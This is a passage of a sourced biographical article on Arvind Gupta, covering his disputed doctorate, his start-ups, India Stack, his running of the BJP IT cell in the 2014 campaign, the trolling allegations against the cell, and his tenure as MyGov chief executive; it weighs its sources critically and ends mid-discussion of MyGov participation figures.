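# Arvind Gupta: the BJP IT cell, MyGov and the Digital India Foundation

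## Engineering, start-ups and the India Stack

Arvind Gupta is an Indian engineer and technology entrepreneur. In 2010 he took charge of the IT cell, the technology and social media unit of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that has governed India under Narendra Modi since 2014. He later ran MyGov, the government's online platform for consulting citizens, and he co-founded and still heads the Digital India Foundation, a technology-policy think tank in New Delhi. He regularly takes part in India's debate on technology and AI, much of which is about who should control the digital systems that most Indians now use.

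He shares his name with a former diplomat who served as India's deputy national security adviser and with a science educator who teaches children to make toys out of rubbish.

### Education and the doctorate

Gupta studied electronics engineering at what is now the Indian Institute of Technology (BHU) in Varanasi, then took a master's in computer science and an MBA at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Profiles agree on these three degrees. Stackforce's *Dr. Arvind Gupta*, a recruitment site's page that looks like a copy of his online CV, gives the dates as 1988 to 1992 for Varanasi and 1992 to 1994 for both Illinois degrees.

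The evidence for a doctorate is less consistent. Elets eGov's *Social Media is most democratic and unbiased media* (2012), an interview in an e-governance magazine, calls him "Dr Arvind Gupta". In 2013 Shashi Bhushan, introducing an interview for the newspaper DNA, described him as a "PhD holder in data analysis from Illinois". ITIF's *Arvind Gupta*, a profile from a Washington technology think tank from around 2015, also gives him the title. Two later profiles from his time at MyGov, the World Economic Forum's *Arvind Gupta* and MIT Solve's *Arvind Gupta*, use "Mr." and list nothing above the master's degrees.

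More recent pages list a different doctorate, from another institution. *Dr. Arvind Gupta*, on the company-directory site The Org, lists a Doctorate in Business Administration (DBA) from the Indian School of Business (ISB). Ashoka University's *Arvind Gupta* lists an "EFPM (DBA)", which is closer to ISB's own terms. The EFPM, or Executive Fellow Programme in Management, is a three-year course for senior professionals that ends with a dissertation defence. ISB's *Executive Fellow Programme in Management Cohort Directory 2025* (2025) describes the programme as "doctoral equivalent" and places Gupta in the 2020 intake.

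ISB's repository has held Gupta's dissertation, *Building Platforms as Digital Public Infrastructure* (2025), since October 2025. It examines why shopkeepers and customers in poorer communities came to trust India's main digital payment system. The study is qualitative and based mostly on interviews, and Gupta thanks several researchers at his own foundation in the acknowledgements. Doctoral-level work therefore supports the ISB claim, though "DBA" paraphrases the school's name for the qualification.

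Gupta's PhD from the University of Illinois is doubtful. ISB's directory lists his earlier degrees as a B.E., an MS and an MBA, though it lists PhDs for other participants. According to his CV, he started work at Oracle in January 1995, less than three years after finishing in Varanasi, which is a short time even for two master's degrees. Only the university could settle the question. Neither the 2012 nor the 2013 article quotes Gupta as claiming a doctorate, so any error may have been the journalists'.

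Gupta certainly held an Eisenhower Fellowship in 2014. The programme, run from Philadelphia, brings mid-career professionals to the United States for a few weeks of meetings in their field. Most profiles describe his as a fellowship for innovation, while ITIF's more specifically links the award to his work for the BJP and its 2014 campaign.

### Consulting and the start-ups

The copied CV is the fullest source on Gupta's working life before politics, so most of this account is his own. He worked as a consultant at Oracle, the database company, in California, then at Ernst & Young's San Francisco practice from May 1996 to March 1997. ITIF's profile also lists banks among his employers, but the CV names none. The nearest match is 3i Infotech, an Indian software company that sold to banks and later hired him.

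In April 1997, by the same account, he founded e-enable Technologies. The firm worked in business intelligence, software that turns a company's sales and accounts into reports for its managers. Business Standard's *3i Infotech buys controlling stake in two companies* (2006) reports that 3i Infotech paid Rs 5.11 crore (51.1 million rupees, then about $1.1 million) for 51% of the Delhi firm. The price valued the whole company at around Rs 10 crore. According to Rediff's *3i Infotech buys stake in US, Indian IT firms* (2006), e-enable had 50 employees and annual revenue of Rs 6.5 crore. Neither report mentions Gupta, but the firm's name, business and buyer all match his CV. The CV dates the acquisition to July 2007, eight months after the announcement, perhaps because 3i bought the remaining shares then. Gupta ran 3i's enterprise-solutions business until August 2010.

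Alongside e-enable, he started Apnacard.com, which ran from December 1999 to December 2002. It combined small payments between individuals with an online loyalty card. India did not get a mass system for such payments until 2016.

Recent profiles name three more ventures: Amplify.ai, ApnaPay and Ideaswall. Ashoka University's page lists Gupta as co-founder of all three, and a 2023 Onmanorama article promoting the outlet's own technology conference credited him with setting them up. Informa Connect's *Dr. Arvind Gupta*, a speaker page for a 2026 investment conference, calls him "a driving force" behind Amplify.ai and ApnaPay, which it describes as successful. The CV gives him smaller roles. It describes Ideaswall as an incubator in Noida, outside Delhi, where he has been "Chief Mentor" since 2013, and lists the other two among start-ups that he advised or whose boards he sat on.

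For Amplify.ai, the CV's version fits the other evidence better. The company made software for automated conversations between brands and customers in messaging apps. Advertising Week's *Mahi de Silva* lists de Silva as co-founder and chief executive from 2016, and the sale announcement carried by HRNxt (2021) names Manoj Malhotra as co-founder and chief technology officer. In April 2021 Echo Wang of Reuters reported that TrillerNet, the parent of the short-video app Triller, had bought the company and was making de Silva its own chief executive. Gupta may well have helped at an early stage, but the founders these reports identify are de Silva and Malhotra.

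ApnaPay's legal name is GTID Solutions Development, and Infyner's *Gtid Solutions Development Private Limited*, a digest of Indian company filings, dates its registration to November 2012. Arvind Gupta is not among the three current and two former directors it lists, but he could still be a founder, since a founder can hold shares without sitting on the board. In the 2022 financial year revenue fell by 96%, to under a million rupees, and the company owed more than it owned. That August, according to TVS Electronics' *Intimation under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements)* (2022), a stock-exchange filing, TVS agreed to pay Rs 2.25 crore for the business and its intellectual property. TVS wanted the software for taking payments on mobile devices. The CV's "successful" is a stretch given these finances, but "acquired by TVSE" is fair shorthand, although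 TVS bought only the business and the company still exists.

### How India Stack works

Two of these ventures, Apnacard.com and ApnaPay, dealt in payments. Payments are also the best-known part of digital public infrastructure, which Gupta now promotes abroad as India's achievement. This infrastructure consists of shared digital systems on which public bodies and private firms build their own services. The Observer Research Foundation's *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* compares these systems to roads and ports. Their components are interoperable and generic, so a bank, a ministry and a two-person start-up can all use the same ones. India Stack is India's collection of such systems, and its three layers are identity, data and payments.

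A loan shows how they fit together. Suppose a shopkeeper needs 50,000 rupees for stock and applies to a lender by phone.

The lender has to know who is applying. Aadhaar, the state's identity system, gives each resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans, and covers more than 1.3 billion people. The shopkeeper approves an identity check, typically with a one-time code, and the lender receives verified personal details within moments. Banks call this eKYC, the electronic form of the legally required "know your customer" check, and it saves the shopkeeper from having to take photocopies to a branch.

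Then the lender wants evidence that the shopkeeper can repay, which another bank holds. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), the consent layer, lets the shopkeeper share it. An Account Aggregator, a licensed go-between, shows the shopkeeper which records the lender wants and why. If the shopkeeper agrees, the other bank sends the statements to the lender through the aggregator. In *Arvind Gupta* (2026), a podcast interview from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Gupta gave a similar example. He said a customer who shares data with bank A to get better credit should not find that bank A has handed it to Google. He called DEPA "techno-legal". The legal part matters because once bank A holds a readable copy, only the law can stop it from passing that copy on.

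Gupta's larger argument for this layer is that lenders who see more kinds of data can better assess applicants, including those a conventional credit check would miss. Sahamati (2025), the industry body for Account Aggregators, makes a related commercial argument that shared systems bring in competitors but also enlarge the market, so an established bank may lose share and still grow.

Finally, once the loan is in the shopkeeper's account, the shop can take payments and make repayments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). A customer scans the shop's QR code with an app such as PhonePe or Google Pay, enters an amount and types a PIN. The instruction goes through the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates UPI. The customer's bank then debits the customer's account, and the shop's bank credits the shop's. The customer and the shop can use different banks and apps.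 Each UPI sale also leaves a record that the shopkeeper can show to the next lender.

UPI is by far the stack's biggest success. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gives its authorisation date as 24 August 2016. In the Stimson interview, Gupta recalled that UPI handled only a couple of million transactions a month in March 2017, and said that it handled 22 billion a month by spring 2026. The business school IIM Bangalore (2025) counts more than 185 billion transactions in the year to March 2025, worth 280 trillion rupees. Gupta attributes much of the early surge to demonetisation, the government's overnight cancellation of high-value banknotes in November 2016. IIM Bangalore agrees that the timing helped, but also credits cheap mobile data, the spread of smartphones, and QR codes that cost merchants almost nothing. In his dissertation, Gupta also credits trust, which he attributes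 to UPI's government ownership and a working complaints procedure.

The shopkeeper could run into several of the stack's weak points. *Digital Public Infrastructure and the Future of Inclusive State Capacity*, published by India Foundation, a separate New Delhi think tank, lists failed fingerprint checks and patchy rural networks, either of which can lock a person out of a service. It also warns that a few private apps carry a large share of UPI payments. Anyone may build on UPI, but this concentration complicates the contrast the theory's advocates draw between open public systems and private platforms that lock in the value they create.

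### iSPIRT and Gupta's part in it

That contrast with private platforms comes from a 2023 paper by the think tank Gateway House and iSPIRT, the Indian Software Product Industry Round Table. iSPIRT is the volunteer body through which Gupta connects himself to India Stack. The paper credits the stack with helping to raise the number of Indian unicorns, start-ups worth over a billion dollars, from 37 in 2021 to 107 in 2023. It reads as unfinished advocacy, with the letters "XYZ" where the amount of foreign investment should be.

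iSPIRT did not begin with payments or identity. Thirty software product companies formed it in early 2013 because they thought Nasscom, the established trade association, paid them too little attention. Forrester's *iSPIRT*, written at the launch, sets out the aims: to draft policy proposals, give product start-ups a forum and persuade small businesses to buy Indian software. Forrester expected the group to struggle to make much impact. Lavakare (2015), in *How iSPIRT is helping Indian software product startups get exposure*, described a loose, volunteer-led organisation modelled on open-source software, whose members had mostly done well already and wanted to work on something larger.

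Gupta's claim to be a founding member appears consistently in ITIF's profile from about 2015, the profiles from his MyGov years and the Stimson interview. The CV dates his membership to February 2013, the month of the launch. Most of these pages probably draw on text that he supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why India’s Premier IT Association Is Getting a Makeover*, an independent account of the founding, quotes a different founder-member, Bharat Goenka of the accounting-software firm Tally. Still, nothing contradicts Gupta's claim, and there is no good reason to doubt it.

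Gupta stops short of claiming that he designed India Stack. He told the Stimson Center that "multiple people" contributed, and that he worked both inside government and among the volunteers "to define what would go into the stack" and how the government should use it. He is claiming to have helped shape policy and find uses for the technology. His party connections make this plausible, but so far his word is the only evidence for it.

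The India Stack is also unlikely to have had a single designer. The government set up the Aadhaar authority in 2009, four years before iSPIRT existed. IIM Bangalore describes UPI as a top-down initiative of the Reserve Bank and NPCI, while the school's case study *Unified Payments Interface (UPI)* credits regulators, banks, financial-technology firms, technologists and civil society groups. By that account, iSPIRT's volunteers were one group among several.

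Some profiles credit Gupta with much more than he has claimed himself. Informa Connect's page puts him, as a founder member of iSPIRT, "at the forefront of implementing DBT throughout India". Government ministries run DBT, or direct benefit transfer, which pays subsidies and welfare straight into people's bank accounts. Onmanorama went further, counting him among the brains behind India's cheap phones and data.

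## The BJP IT cell and the 2014 election

The BJP IT cell is a small party unit under a convenor whom the party president appoints, though Indians often use "IT cell" to mean anyone who argues for the BJP online. In 2012 Gupta told Elets eGov that the cell's job was to modernise the party's internal workings, use technology to reach voters and handle policy on the IT industry. Social media was one of its tools and soon became the most prominent.

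Prodyut Bora, a business-school graduate, founded the cell in 2007 at the request of Rajnath Singh, then party president. In paranjoy.in's *Who Were the Key Players Responsible for Facebook’s Support to Modi*, part of an investigation into Facebook's ties with the BJP, Bora said he had meant the cell to bring leaders closer to their supporters, and that abusing people was never part of its mandate. He had quit the party's national executive in 2015 in protest at Modi's style of leadership.

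Nitin Gadkari, the new party president, named Gupta convenor of the BJP's IT cell on 12 July 2010, according to Governance Now's *Arvind Gupta appointed as convenor of BJP's IT cell* (2010). The BJP had 34 cells at the time, and Gadkari also appointed a head of the bio-energy cell that day.

Three other teams worked on Modi's 2014 campaign, separately from Gupta's team in Delhi. Rajesh Jain, a Mumbai internet entrepreneur, paid for his own operation, which analysed voter data and ran a volunteer website and a pro-BJP news site. Prashant Kishor, a political strategist, organised events such as discussions over tea. Hiren Joshi worked on Modi's personal image from the chief minister's office in Gujarat, the state Modi then governed. Vinit Goenka, then the IT cell's national co-convenor, told paranjoy.in that the teams ran like a relay race and shared information only on a "need to know" basis.

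This makes it hard to say how many people the digital campaign employed. After the election, Gupta told Dataquest's *Harvesting Social Media* that the digital team had 40 people, with almost 25 in Delhi, 10 in Gujarat and 5 in Mumbai. That figure cannot include all of Jain's staff, since Jain later said he had built a team of 100.

### How the campaign worked

Planning began in early 2010, after the party's heavy defeat in 2009. Gupta treated the state elections that followed as practice, and told Dataquest that the 2013 ones were the semi-finals.

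The campaign's basic unit was the polling booth, which serves a village or a few streets. A party can see where its support lies in far more detail from booth results than from constituency totals. Gupta's team sorted the booths by how many people nearby had internet access. In a talk covered by exchange4media's *Smart digital plan and micro data key to winning campaigns* (2014), he said that 160 seats were digitally strong and 200 were "digitally dark". The party put more volunteers in the dark areas.

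Gupta has given conflicting figures for how many booths the party had data on. Chopra (2014), in *'Big data is like teenage sex'*, a report of another talk that month, quotes him as saying that the data covered 360,000 booths. In 2026 he told the Stimson Center that the campaign had data for every booth in India, and he put the total at 1.1 million. The 2014 figure is probably more reliable because he gave it within months of the vote.

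(Chopra's report also bears on Gupta's doubtful Illinois doctorate. Gupta told the audience that the conference's theme, social intelligence for business, had been the topic of his PhD. That makes a journalist's error a less likely explanation, though he could have meant research he never finished.)

Jain's team built its own voter database. It copied electoral rolls and booth records from public sources, then sorted voters by location, caste and religion. It added mobile numbers through "missed call" drives, in which supporters ring a number and hang up before anyone answers, so the call is free. The team texted back to ask for the caller's voter ID details, and on polling day it could check whether known supporters had voted. One anonymous source told paranjoy.in that a special database identified Muslims and other minorities so that the party's social media managers also knew whom to leave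 out.

With this information the campaign could adapt its language, the issues it raised and, Gupta says, even its choice of candidate to each place. It also reacted to events as they happened. When Modi said in October 2013 that India should build toilets before temples, Gupta's analysts studied the online reaction and found that 45% of floating voters agreed. The team then promoted the remark, and by its own measure agreement rose to 68%. Gupta did not explain how the analysts identified floating voters, and online comments are a poor guide to the views of people who are not online.

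Volunteers did much of the work. Gupta put their number at 2.2 million, a figure that may include everyone who signed up. Goenka described a network of 78,000 people fully engaged in promoting the party, with one member of each local group assigned to social media. Gupta told Dataquest, "We organized a lot of volunteers online but the execution happened offline."

Online donations helped the party recruit volunteers as well as raise money, because each one showed where a likely volunteer lived. Gupta recalls that when he set up a payment gateway for the party in 2010, the provider asked about his refund policy because it had never had a political party as a customer. He says small donors paid for the whole digital campaign, but this leaves out Jain, who spent his own money on his part of it.

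Modi addressed more than 400 rallies. The party streamed them online and let people without internet access listen by phone; Gupta said 220,000 callers heard the rally in Patna. Three-dimensional projections, usually called holograms, let Modi appear in towns he could not visit. The party had first tried these in Gujarat, and Kishor's team supervised them in the national campaign. The National Digital Operations Centre at the party's Delhi headquarters, where Gupta was based, oversaw the volunteers, donations and social media.

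### Did technology win a third of the seats?

In June 2026 Gupta told the Stimson Center that technology "was credited with" at least a third of the BJP's victory, but he did not say by whom. The party won 282 of the 543 seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. If a third of the victory means a third of those seats, Modi owed his outright majority to the digital campaign, because without those 94 seats the party would have had 188, and it needed 272 for a majority.

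The closest thing to independent support is an April 2013 study by the IRIS Knowledge Foundation and the Internet and Mobile Association of India. It identified 160 "high impact" constituencies where social media could influence the result, according to paranjoy.in's *Did Facebook in India Help BJP and Modi?* (2019). Gupta used the same number in his interview with Bhushan before the election. In June 2014, he presented it as the party's own finding, according to exchange4media's *Arvind Gupta on how digital media became BJP's election-winning ally* (2014), though it probably came from the study.

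The study was a forecast made a year before the vote. If technology mattered only in those 160 seats, it would have had to win the BJP almost three in five of them to account for 94. Those would all have to be seats the party would otherwise have lost, and it would surely have won some of the 160 anyway. Gupta could fairly reply that booth data and phone calls also worked where few people used Facebook, but then the 160 seats would no longer support his estimate, and no other evidence has replaced them.

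Voter surveys would be a better test. Lokniti, a research programme at the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies in Delhi, asks large samples of Indians after each national election how they voted and which media they follow. Even with such data, the comparison is difficult because Indians who were online in 2014 were on average younger, richer and more urban than other Indians, and may have preferred Modi for other reasons. A good estimate would have to compare similar voters whom the campaign did and did not reach, then convert the difference in votes into seats, and Gupta cited no work of this kind.

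The reach of social media was still modest. During the campaign 29 million people posted, commented on, shared or liked something about the election on Facebook, compared with more than 800 million registered voters. This is a rough measure of reach, since many others will have read posts without responding or heard about them from relatives.

Gupta was also more modest in 2014, when he said that the party had spent about 5% of its campaign budget on digital media and was "lucky" to have a strong product in Modi. He liked to say that good marketing cannot sell a bad product. The Congress party, which led the outgoing government, was by then facing serious corruption scandals, and Gupta partly blamed its defeat on poor communication.

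The figure of "at least a third" is a campaigner's estimate. Gupta's team can claim only some of the credit given to technology, since the voter database was largely Jain's work and Kishor oversaw the holograms. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the BJP used digital tools earlier and better than its rivals and that Gupta ran a central part of the effort.

### When Gupta stopped running the cell

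The end of Gupta's time in charge is harder to date than the beginning. Amit Shah, who became party president after the election, dissolved all the cells and then set up departments. Millennium Post's *Shah rejigs BJP core team, brings in close confidants* (2015) reported on 8 July that Gupta "will continue to look after" the department for IT, the website and social media. NDTV's *BJP President Amit Shah Gives Key Roles to Confidants* (2016) has the same list but seems to carry a later date. Neither report mentions Amit Malviya, the former banker who went on to run the party's social media.

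Yet Mohan's Business Standard profile, *Amit Malviya, BJP's digital messenger* (2017), says that Malviya had replaced Gupta by mid-2015. That looks slightly too early, because an interview carried by India TV still calls Gupta the IT cell's chief and refers to the government's first 15 months, which places it around August 2015. ThePrint's *Why BJP has replaced Amit Malviya as party’s IT cell chief* (2026) instead says that the party gave the two men joint charge of IT, the website and social media in 2015.

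In December 2016 Gupta said that he had not "directly supervised social media activities since 2015". But when a Stimson Center interviewer described him as national head of the party's information and technology department from 2010 to 2017, he answered, "That is absolutely correct."

A division of labour would explain most of this. Malviya could have taken over social media in the second half of 2015 while Gupta kept the technology side and the title until 2017. FactorDaily still called Gupta national head of the IT department in December 2016, and when Malviya left his job, he described it as heading the "Social Media Department". But no report from 2015 describes such a split, and the July list assigned both roles to Gupta. It is safe to say that Gupta ran the whole operation from July 2010 until at least the summer of 2015, and he probably kept a technology role after that.

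Malviya stayed until 17 August 2026, when the party replaced him with Deepak Mhaskey, a former chemistry professor from the state of Chhattisgarh, according to ThePrint's *Chhattisgarh leader Deepak Mhaskey replaces Amit Malviya* (2026). The change followed protests by young Indians that had caught the party's online team unprepared. Party figures who spoke to ThePrint also complained of too much aggression and of posts that critics had exposed as false, although one senior leader defended Malviya's record and said the party simply needed new faces.

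### Sadhavi Khosla's allegations

The date of the handover matters because of an accusation about November 2015. In December 2016 the journalist Swati Chaturvedi published *I Am a Troll* (Chaturvedi, 2016), alleging that the BJP organised online abuse of its critics. She says she researched the book for nearly two years and met trolls and party leaders. She also describes the sexual slander she suffered online, about which she filed a police complaint in 2015. Her main named witness against Gupta was Sadhavi Khosla, a marketing professional who said she had volunteered at the National Digital Operations Centre for almost two years, until late 2015.

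Khosla alleged that Gupta's core team ran about 20 WhatsApp groups of volunteers and used them to send targets and hashtags. She said there was a "hit list" of journalists, including the television presenters Barkha Dutt and Rajdeep Sardesai, and that she left after seeing rape threats against women on it.

Khosla's most specific allegation was that the IT cell had organised an online campaign against the film star Aamir Khan. On 23 November 2015 Khan said at an awards ceremony that his wife had asked whether they should leave India, because she feared for their child. The campaign then pressed Snapdeal, a shopping site, to drop him as its brand ambassador. Snapdeal let his contract lapse at the end of January 2016. Khosla gave Chaturvedi WhatsApp messages as proof of the IT cell's role.

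According to The Wire (2016), Gupta's message asked recipients to sign a petition urging Snapdeal to drop Khan, and included a link. Another message, which began "Time to attack Snapdeal", told people to threaten the company with ruin. The Quint's *Sadhavi Khosla Wasn’t Part of BJP’s IT Cell* dates the second message to 24 November and, like The Wire, attributes it to a group called the Hindu Defence League. Scroll.in's *Was asked to push Snapdeal to drop Aamir Khan* lists it among the messages that Khosla said came from Gupta. The more detailed reports separate the two messages, so the threatening one is poor evidence against him.

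Gupta denied the allegations. In six tweets on 28 December 2016, he wrote that neither the BJP nor its IT cell had ever encouraged trolling, that Khosla had never belonged to the cell, and that she had joined the Congress campaign after the BJP refused to give her work in Punjab. In BuzzFeed News' *Modi's Political Party Creates Abusive Social Media Campaigns And Breeds Internet Trolls*, he called the book "a work of fiction" and said that nobody had asked his side to comment. He had made a similar defence in the India TV interview before the book came out, saying that the party gave supporters correct information and guidelines on conduct but could not control how they used either.

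Khosla replied by posting an email she had apparently sent Gupta in February 2015, well before the dispute, in which she wrote about her work as an IT cell volunteer and gave her views on the party's campaign in Punjab. She also denied any link with Congress. The email supports her claim to have volunteered, but it also shows the interest in Punjab that Gupta described. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since Nagarajan (2017), in *I Am Against Any Kind of Hatred Being Spread*, quotes her as saying that she was "neither a member nor an employee" of the party, and Gupta may not have counted volunteers as part of the cell.

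If the petition message is genuine, it shows that a senior party official asked volunteers to help get an actor dropped from an advertising contract over a political remark. The message contains no abuse or threats. Gupta called it "a supposed Whatsapp forward" and did not say in his tweets whether he had sent it. He added that a call for a peaceful economic boycott is legitimate free speech. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but it is odd that he needed it if the party had no part in the petition. The defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, a BJP politician, had made things worse that July by saying, in remarks widely taken to be about Khan and Snapdeal, that "a team" had been working on the matter. He did not say whose team it was.

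The more serious allegation, that Gupta directed the abuse, rests on Khosla's word and on whatever Chaturvedi's other sources told her. Khosla's account is more qualified than many headlines about it. She told an interviewer that nobody "was made to tweet in any particular way", as reported by Counterview (2017). She said the organisers set targets and an agenda, and volunteers and employees then tweeted on their own. *India’s ruling BJP ordered online abuse of opponents, claims book* (2016), in The Kathmandu Post, paraphrases her as saying that campaigns often turned into religious and sexual abuse "whether intended by the BJP or not". If her account is accurate, the organisers could be responsible for choosing targets when they knew that abuse tended to follow, even if they ordered no threats.

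In his defence, Gupta also told The Hindu that he was not head of the IT cell when the Snapdeal campaign allegedly took place. Malviya may have taken over by late November 2015, which would weaken the charge. But Gupta later agreed that he led the department until 2017. Both statements can be true only if he was distinguishing social media from technology, or the old cell from the department that replaced it. Even if Malviya was in charge, Gupta could have messaged volunteers he already knew. Khosla's wider allegations also reach back to early 2014, when Gupta undoubtedly ran the cell.

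### AI in campaigns and neutral platforms

Gupta still defends using new technology in elections, and told the Stimson Center that AI in campaigns is "fair game" if the people using it are open about it and mean well. He presents this as the same approach taken in 2014, when the holograms showed Modi giving a speech he had really given. His current example is Bhashini, a government-backed AI system that translates Modi's Hindi speeches into other Indian languages. He says it has sometimes failed at live events, but that the audience always knows it is hearing a machine translation. He contrasts this with the deepfakes that appear almost weekly, in which a fake Modi recommends a get-rich-quick scheme.

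Gupta wants genuine videos to carry a watermark, because forgers will not label their own work. If every genuine video carries one, people can learn to distrust videos without it. This could work for official speeches, provided that forgers cannot copy the mark and that it survives being forwarded on WhatsApp. It would do less about the methods that made the 2014 campaign distinctive, such as messages written for a single polling booth. A voter who receives one may know who sent it but not what the neighbouring village was told.

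His view of social media companies has changed more. In 2012, when the BJP was in opposition, he told Elets eGov that social media was "the most democratic and unbiased media", with no single owner and no influential shareholders, and that self-regulation and existing law were enough to deal with harmful content. In 2026 he said that platforms had turned out to have their own biases, promoting some content and suppressing other content. He now calls for "platform neutrality", by analogy with net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

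The BJP benefited from its relations with Facebook. The company's employees in India ran training workshops for IT cell members before the 2014 election, according to paranjoy.in, and Goenka said of the company and the party that "we helped each other". Gupta, by then working for the government, declined to comment on the record.

The analogy with net neutrality is also weaker than it sounds, because a provider can carry every packet of data in the same way, but a social media feed has to put some posts above others. Gupta objects to platforms acting as judges, yet he praises India for being "very strict" in making them remove content that threatens national security or democracy. If platforms don't decide which posts do that, the government often will, and opposition parties may not find the government any more neutral.

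## MyGov, 2018 to 2019

In February 2018 Gupta became chief executive of MyGov, the government's consultation platform. He held the post for about 17 months, through the general election of spring 2019. He presented the job as opening policymaking to ordinary people, though one newspaper reported that he was also meant to shape the government's image on social media before the election.

### What MyGov is for

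MyGov is a government website where people can comment on policies and help with public projects. Modi launched it on 26 July 2014, two months after taking office. The launch statement, narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister launches MyGov, a platform for citizen engagement towards Surajya*, described two functions, "Discuss" and "Do". Under "Discuss", users comment on subjects such as the coming budget, and in "Do" tasks they make something, often a logo or a slogan. By late 2016 the site also had polls, surveys and quizzes, according to a ministerial answer, Lok Sabha's *MyGov Website* (2016).

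In mid-2018, Gupta told Basu and Lin in *Exclusive Interview*, an article on the news site GovInsider, "You can have a decision or a policy election every few hours." This blurred the difference between voting and consultation, whose result binds nobody. Comments can arrive that fast, but the people who write them have chosen to take part and may be quite unlike those who haven't, so even a large majority of comments is not a mandate.

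Complaints go to CPGRAMS, a government grievance portal separate from MyGov, which someone can use if their pension has not arrived. It received 2.9 million complaints in 2024, and officials resolved 90.5% of them, according to PTI's *90.5 per cent of public grievances received in 2024 redressed* (2025). Officials can record whether they have dealt with a complaint because it concerns a particular case, but a suggestion about pensions in general has no such end point. The MyGov figures that ministers gave parliament in July 2026 count participants but not suggestions adopted.

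MyGov also publicises the government's work, and some of its activities are hard to classify as either participation or publicity. People take part in a quiz on the government's achievements, for example, but they are meant to learn the official account rather than comment on it.

### Gupta's appointment

Gupta was not MyGov's first chief executive. Gaurav Dwivedi, a career civil servant, held the post by August 2016, when a photo caption from PIB (2016), the government's press office, identified him as CEO. Prasar Bharati, the public broadcaster that Dwivedi later headed, describes him as MyGov's first CEO. Gupta's recent profiles do not contradict this, and the NPS Trust, a pension body, describes Gupta only as a former chief executive. Basu and Lin's introduction could have encouraged the belief that he was the first, because it mentions the 2014 launch and then calls him "The person who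 has made this happen".

The Asian Age's *Modi's 2014 social media strategist put in charge of shaping govt image* reported on 6 March 2018 that Gupta had been appointed the month before. On 9 July 2019 he tweeted "My term has ended!!", according to Business Standard's *Arvind Gupta completes tenure as MyGov CEO* (2019). Business Standard's *Abhishek Singh new MyGov CEO* (2019) quotes the cabinet committee's order appointing his successor, Abhishek Singh, a civil servant, that October. The Asian Age quotes no such order for Gupta, so his exact start date and the terms of his appointment are unclear.

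### How a suggestion reaches a ministry

Before Gupta's time at MyGov, for example, the finance ministry invited ideas for the 2016 budget, and a man from Hazaribag, in eastern India, proposed funding groups of villages to give them urban facilities such as solar power.

He could do this because the ministry had opened a discussion. MyGov's *Case Study* explains that the platform's designers allowed no activity without a ministry's backing, so that each discussion would lead to some planned government action. This rule keeps people from wasting their time, but it also lets ministries choose the subjects. The Hindu reported in 2016 that 45% of the platform's discussion posts were about Smart Cities, the government's urban-renewal programme, and that campaigns the government promoted did best.

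By January 2016 the budget discussion had drawn more than 1,600 responses, according to Mookerji's *What the aam aadmi wants from the FM*. *MyGov Initiative* (Lok Sabha, 2015), a minister's answer, says that MyGov analysed contributions and forwarded them to ministries. Gupta planned to automate more of this work. "We will rank them using our own algorithms for relevance", he told Basu and Lin, so that officials could get through them more easily.

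He did not explain what made a comment relevant, although a busy official may read only the top of the list. Ranking comments by how many people had made the same point would bury an idea that only one person had thought of, and ranking them by closeness to the ministry's draft would bury objections to the whole policy. Basu and Lin also raised the risk that the system might exclude comments because of the writer's politics.

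The ministry then decides whether to accept the idea. PIB's *Public Consultations on Budget, NEP, Data Protection and Aadhaar Reforms Bring Citizens* (2026) calls acceptance the "prerogative" of ministries, which also decide whether to report what they did with the suggestions.

The February 2016 budget promised 300 "Rurban" clusters, and MyGov's *Citizen Ideas reflected in the Union Budget 2016-17* printed the Hazaribag man's suggestion beside the proposal. The match does not show that he influenced the ministry, which may have had the plan already. Among more than 1,600 suggestions, a few will resemble almost any budget proposal. A draft that changed after the discussion, or an internal paper citing the suggestion, would be much better evidence of influence.

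### Gupta's two success stories

Gupta gave Basu and Lin two examples of citizens' ideas that had become policy. He credited "a MyGov champion" with the idea for SWAYAM, a government platform for online university courses that by then had 2.5 million students, and said the idea had gone into a budget proposal. In its account of the 2015-16 budget, MyGov attributes more than a dozen proposals to citizens, from gold bonds to tax relief for yoga, but SWAYAM is not among them. SWAYAM is also absent from an undated parliamentary answer in which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology listed uses of citizens' suggestions. Neither list is presented as complete, so Gupta could be right, but he did not give the contributor's name or the date.

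His other example, banking through post offices, has more support. He said that a contributor had proposed it for rural areas, where post offices are much more common than banks, and that the India Post Payments Bank would open that August with 650 branches. MyGov attributes the 2015-16 budget's plan to use the postal network to citizens' suggestions, and a Government of India list of that budget's announcements includes the plan.

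However, AIPEUP4 Odisha's *Budget to boost Digital India vision* (2016), a post on a postal union's blog, reports that India Post already had 230 branches offering "anywhere banking" and four cash machines in May 2014, two months before MyGov existed. The government therefore probably did not first get the idea of post-office banking from MyGov, though a contributor may have helped to show that people wanted more of it.

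### Consultation by default and AI

In his boldest claim, Gupta told Basu and Lin that the government put every policy out for comment on MyGov "by default" before announcing it, although the law did not require this.

The number of discussions makes this hard to believe. MyGov had hosted 773 by June 2018 and 906 by around 2021, according to its own figures. That is about 44 a year, or less than one for each of the more than 50 ministries that had used the platform. Some discussions were not about draft policies. Ministries can also consult through their own websites, so they may have consulted more widely, but they did not put every policy on MyGov.

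Gupta also wanted the platform to reach people who had no internet access or did not write in English or Hindi. A toll-free line already took suggestions by phone, and MyGov confirms that it built a system for recording voice messages to Modi's monthly radio programme, *Mann Ki Baat*. Gupta's team hoped to use AI to interpret contributions in India's many languages. Basu and Lin reported that MyGov had also launched a speech-to-text function on its website for people with disabilities or poor connections.

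Progress on the AI plans seems to have been slow. Ajit Kumar took charge of MyGov in November 2025, according to Indian Masterminds, and still lists speech-to-text in several languages among its planned features. Kumar's *Keeping Citizens at the Centre of India's AI Story* describes a chatbot that gave out Covid-19 information and vaccination certificates during the pandemic. The chatbot was useful, but it answered citizens' questions, whereas Gupta had wanted AI to help officials understand citizens' views. By 2026 the MyGov site was available in 12 languages.

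### How many people took part?

Basu and Lin reported that MyGov had 6.3 million registered users and 388 million comments across 779 discussions. That would average about 500,000 comments per discussion and more than 60 per registered user.

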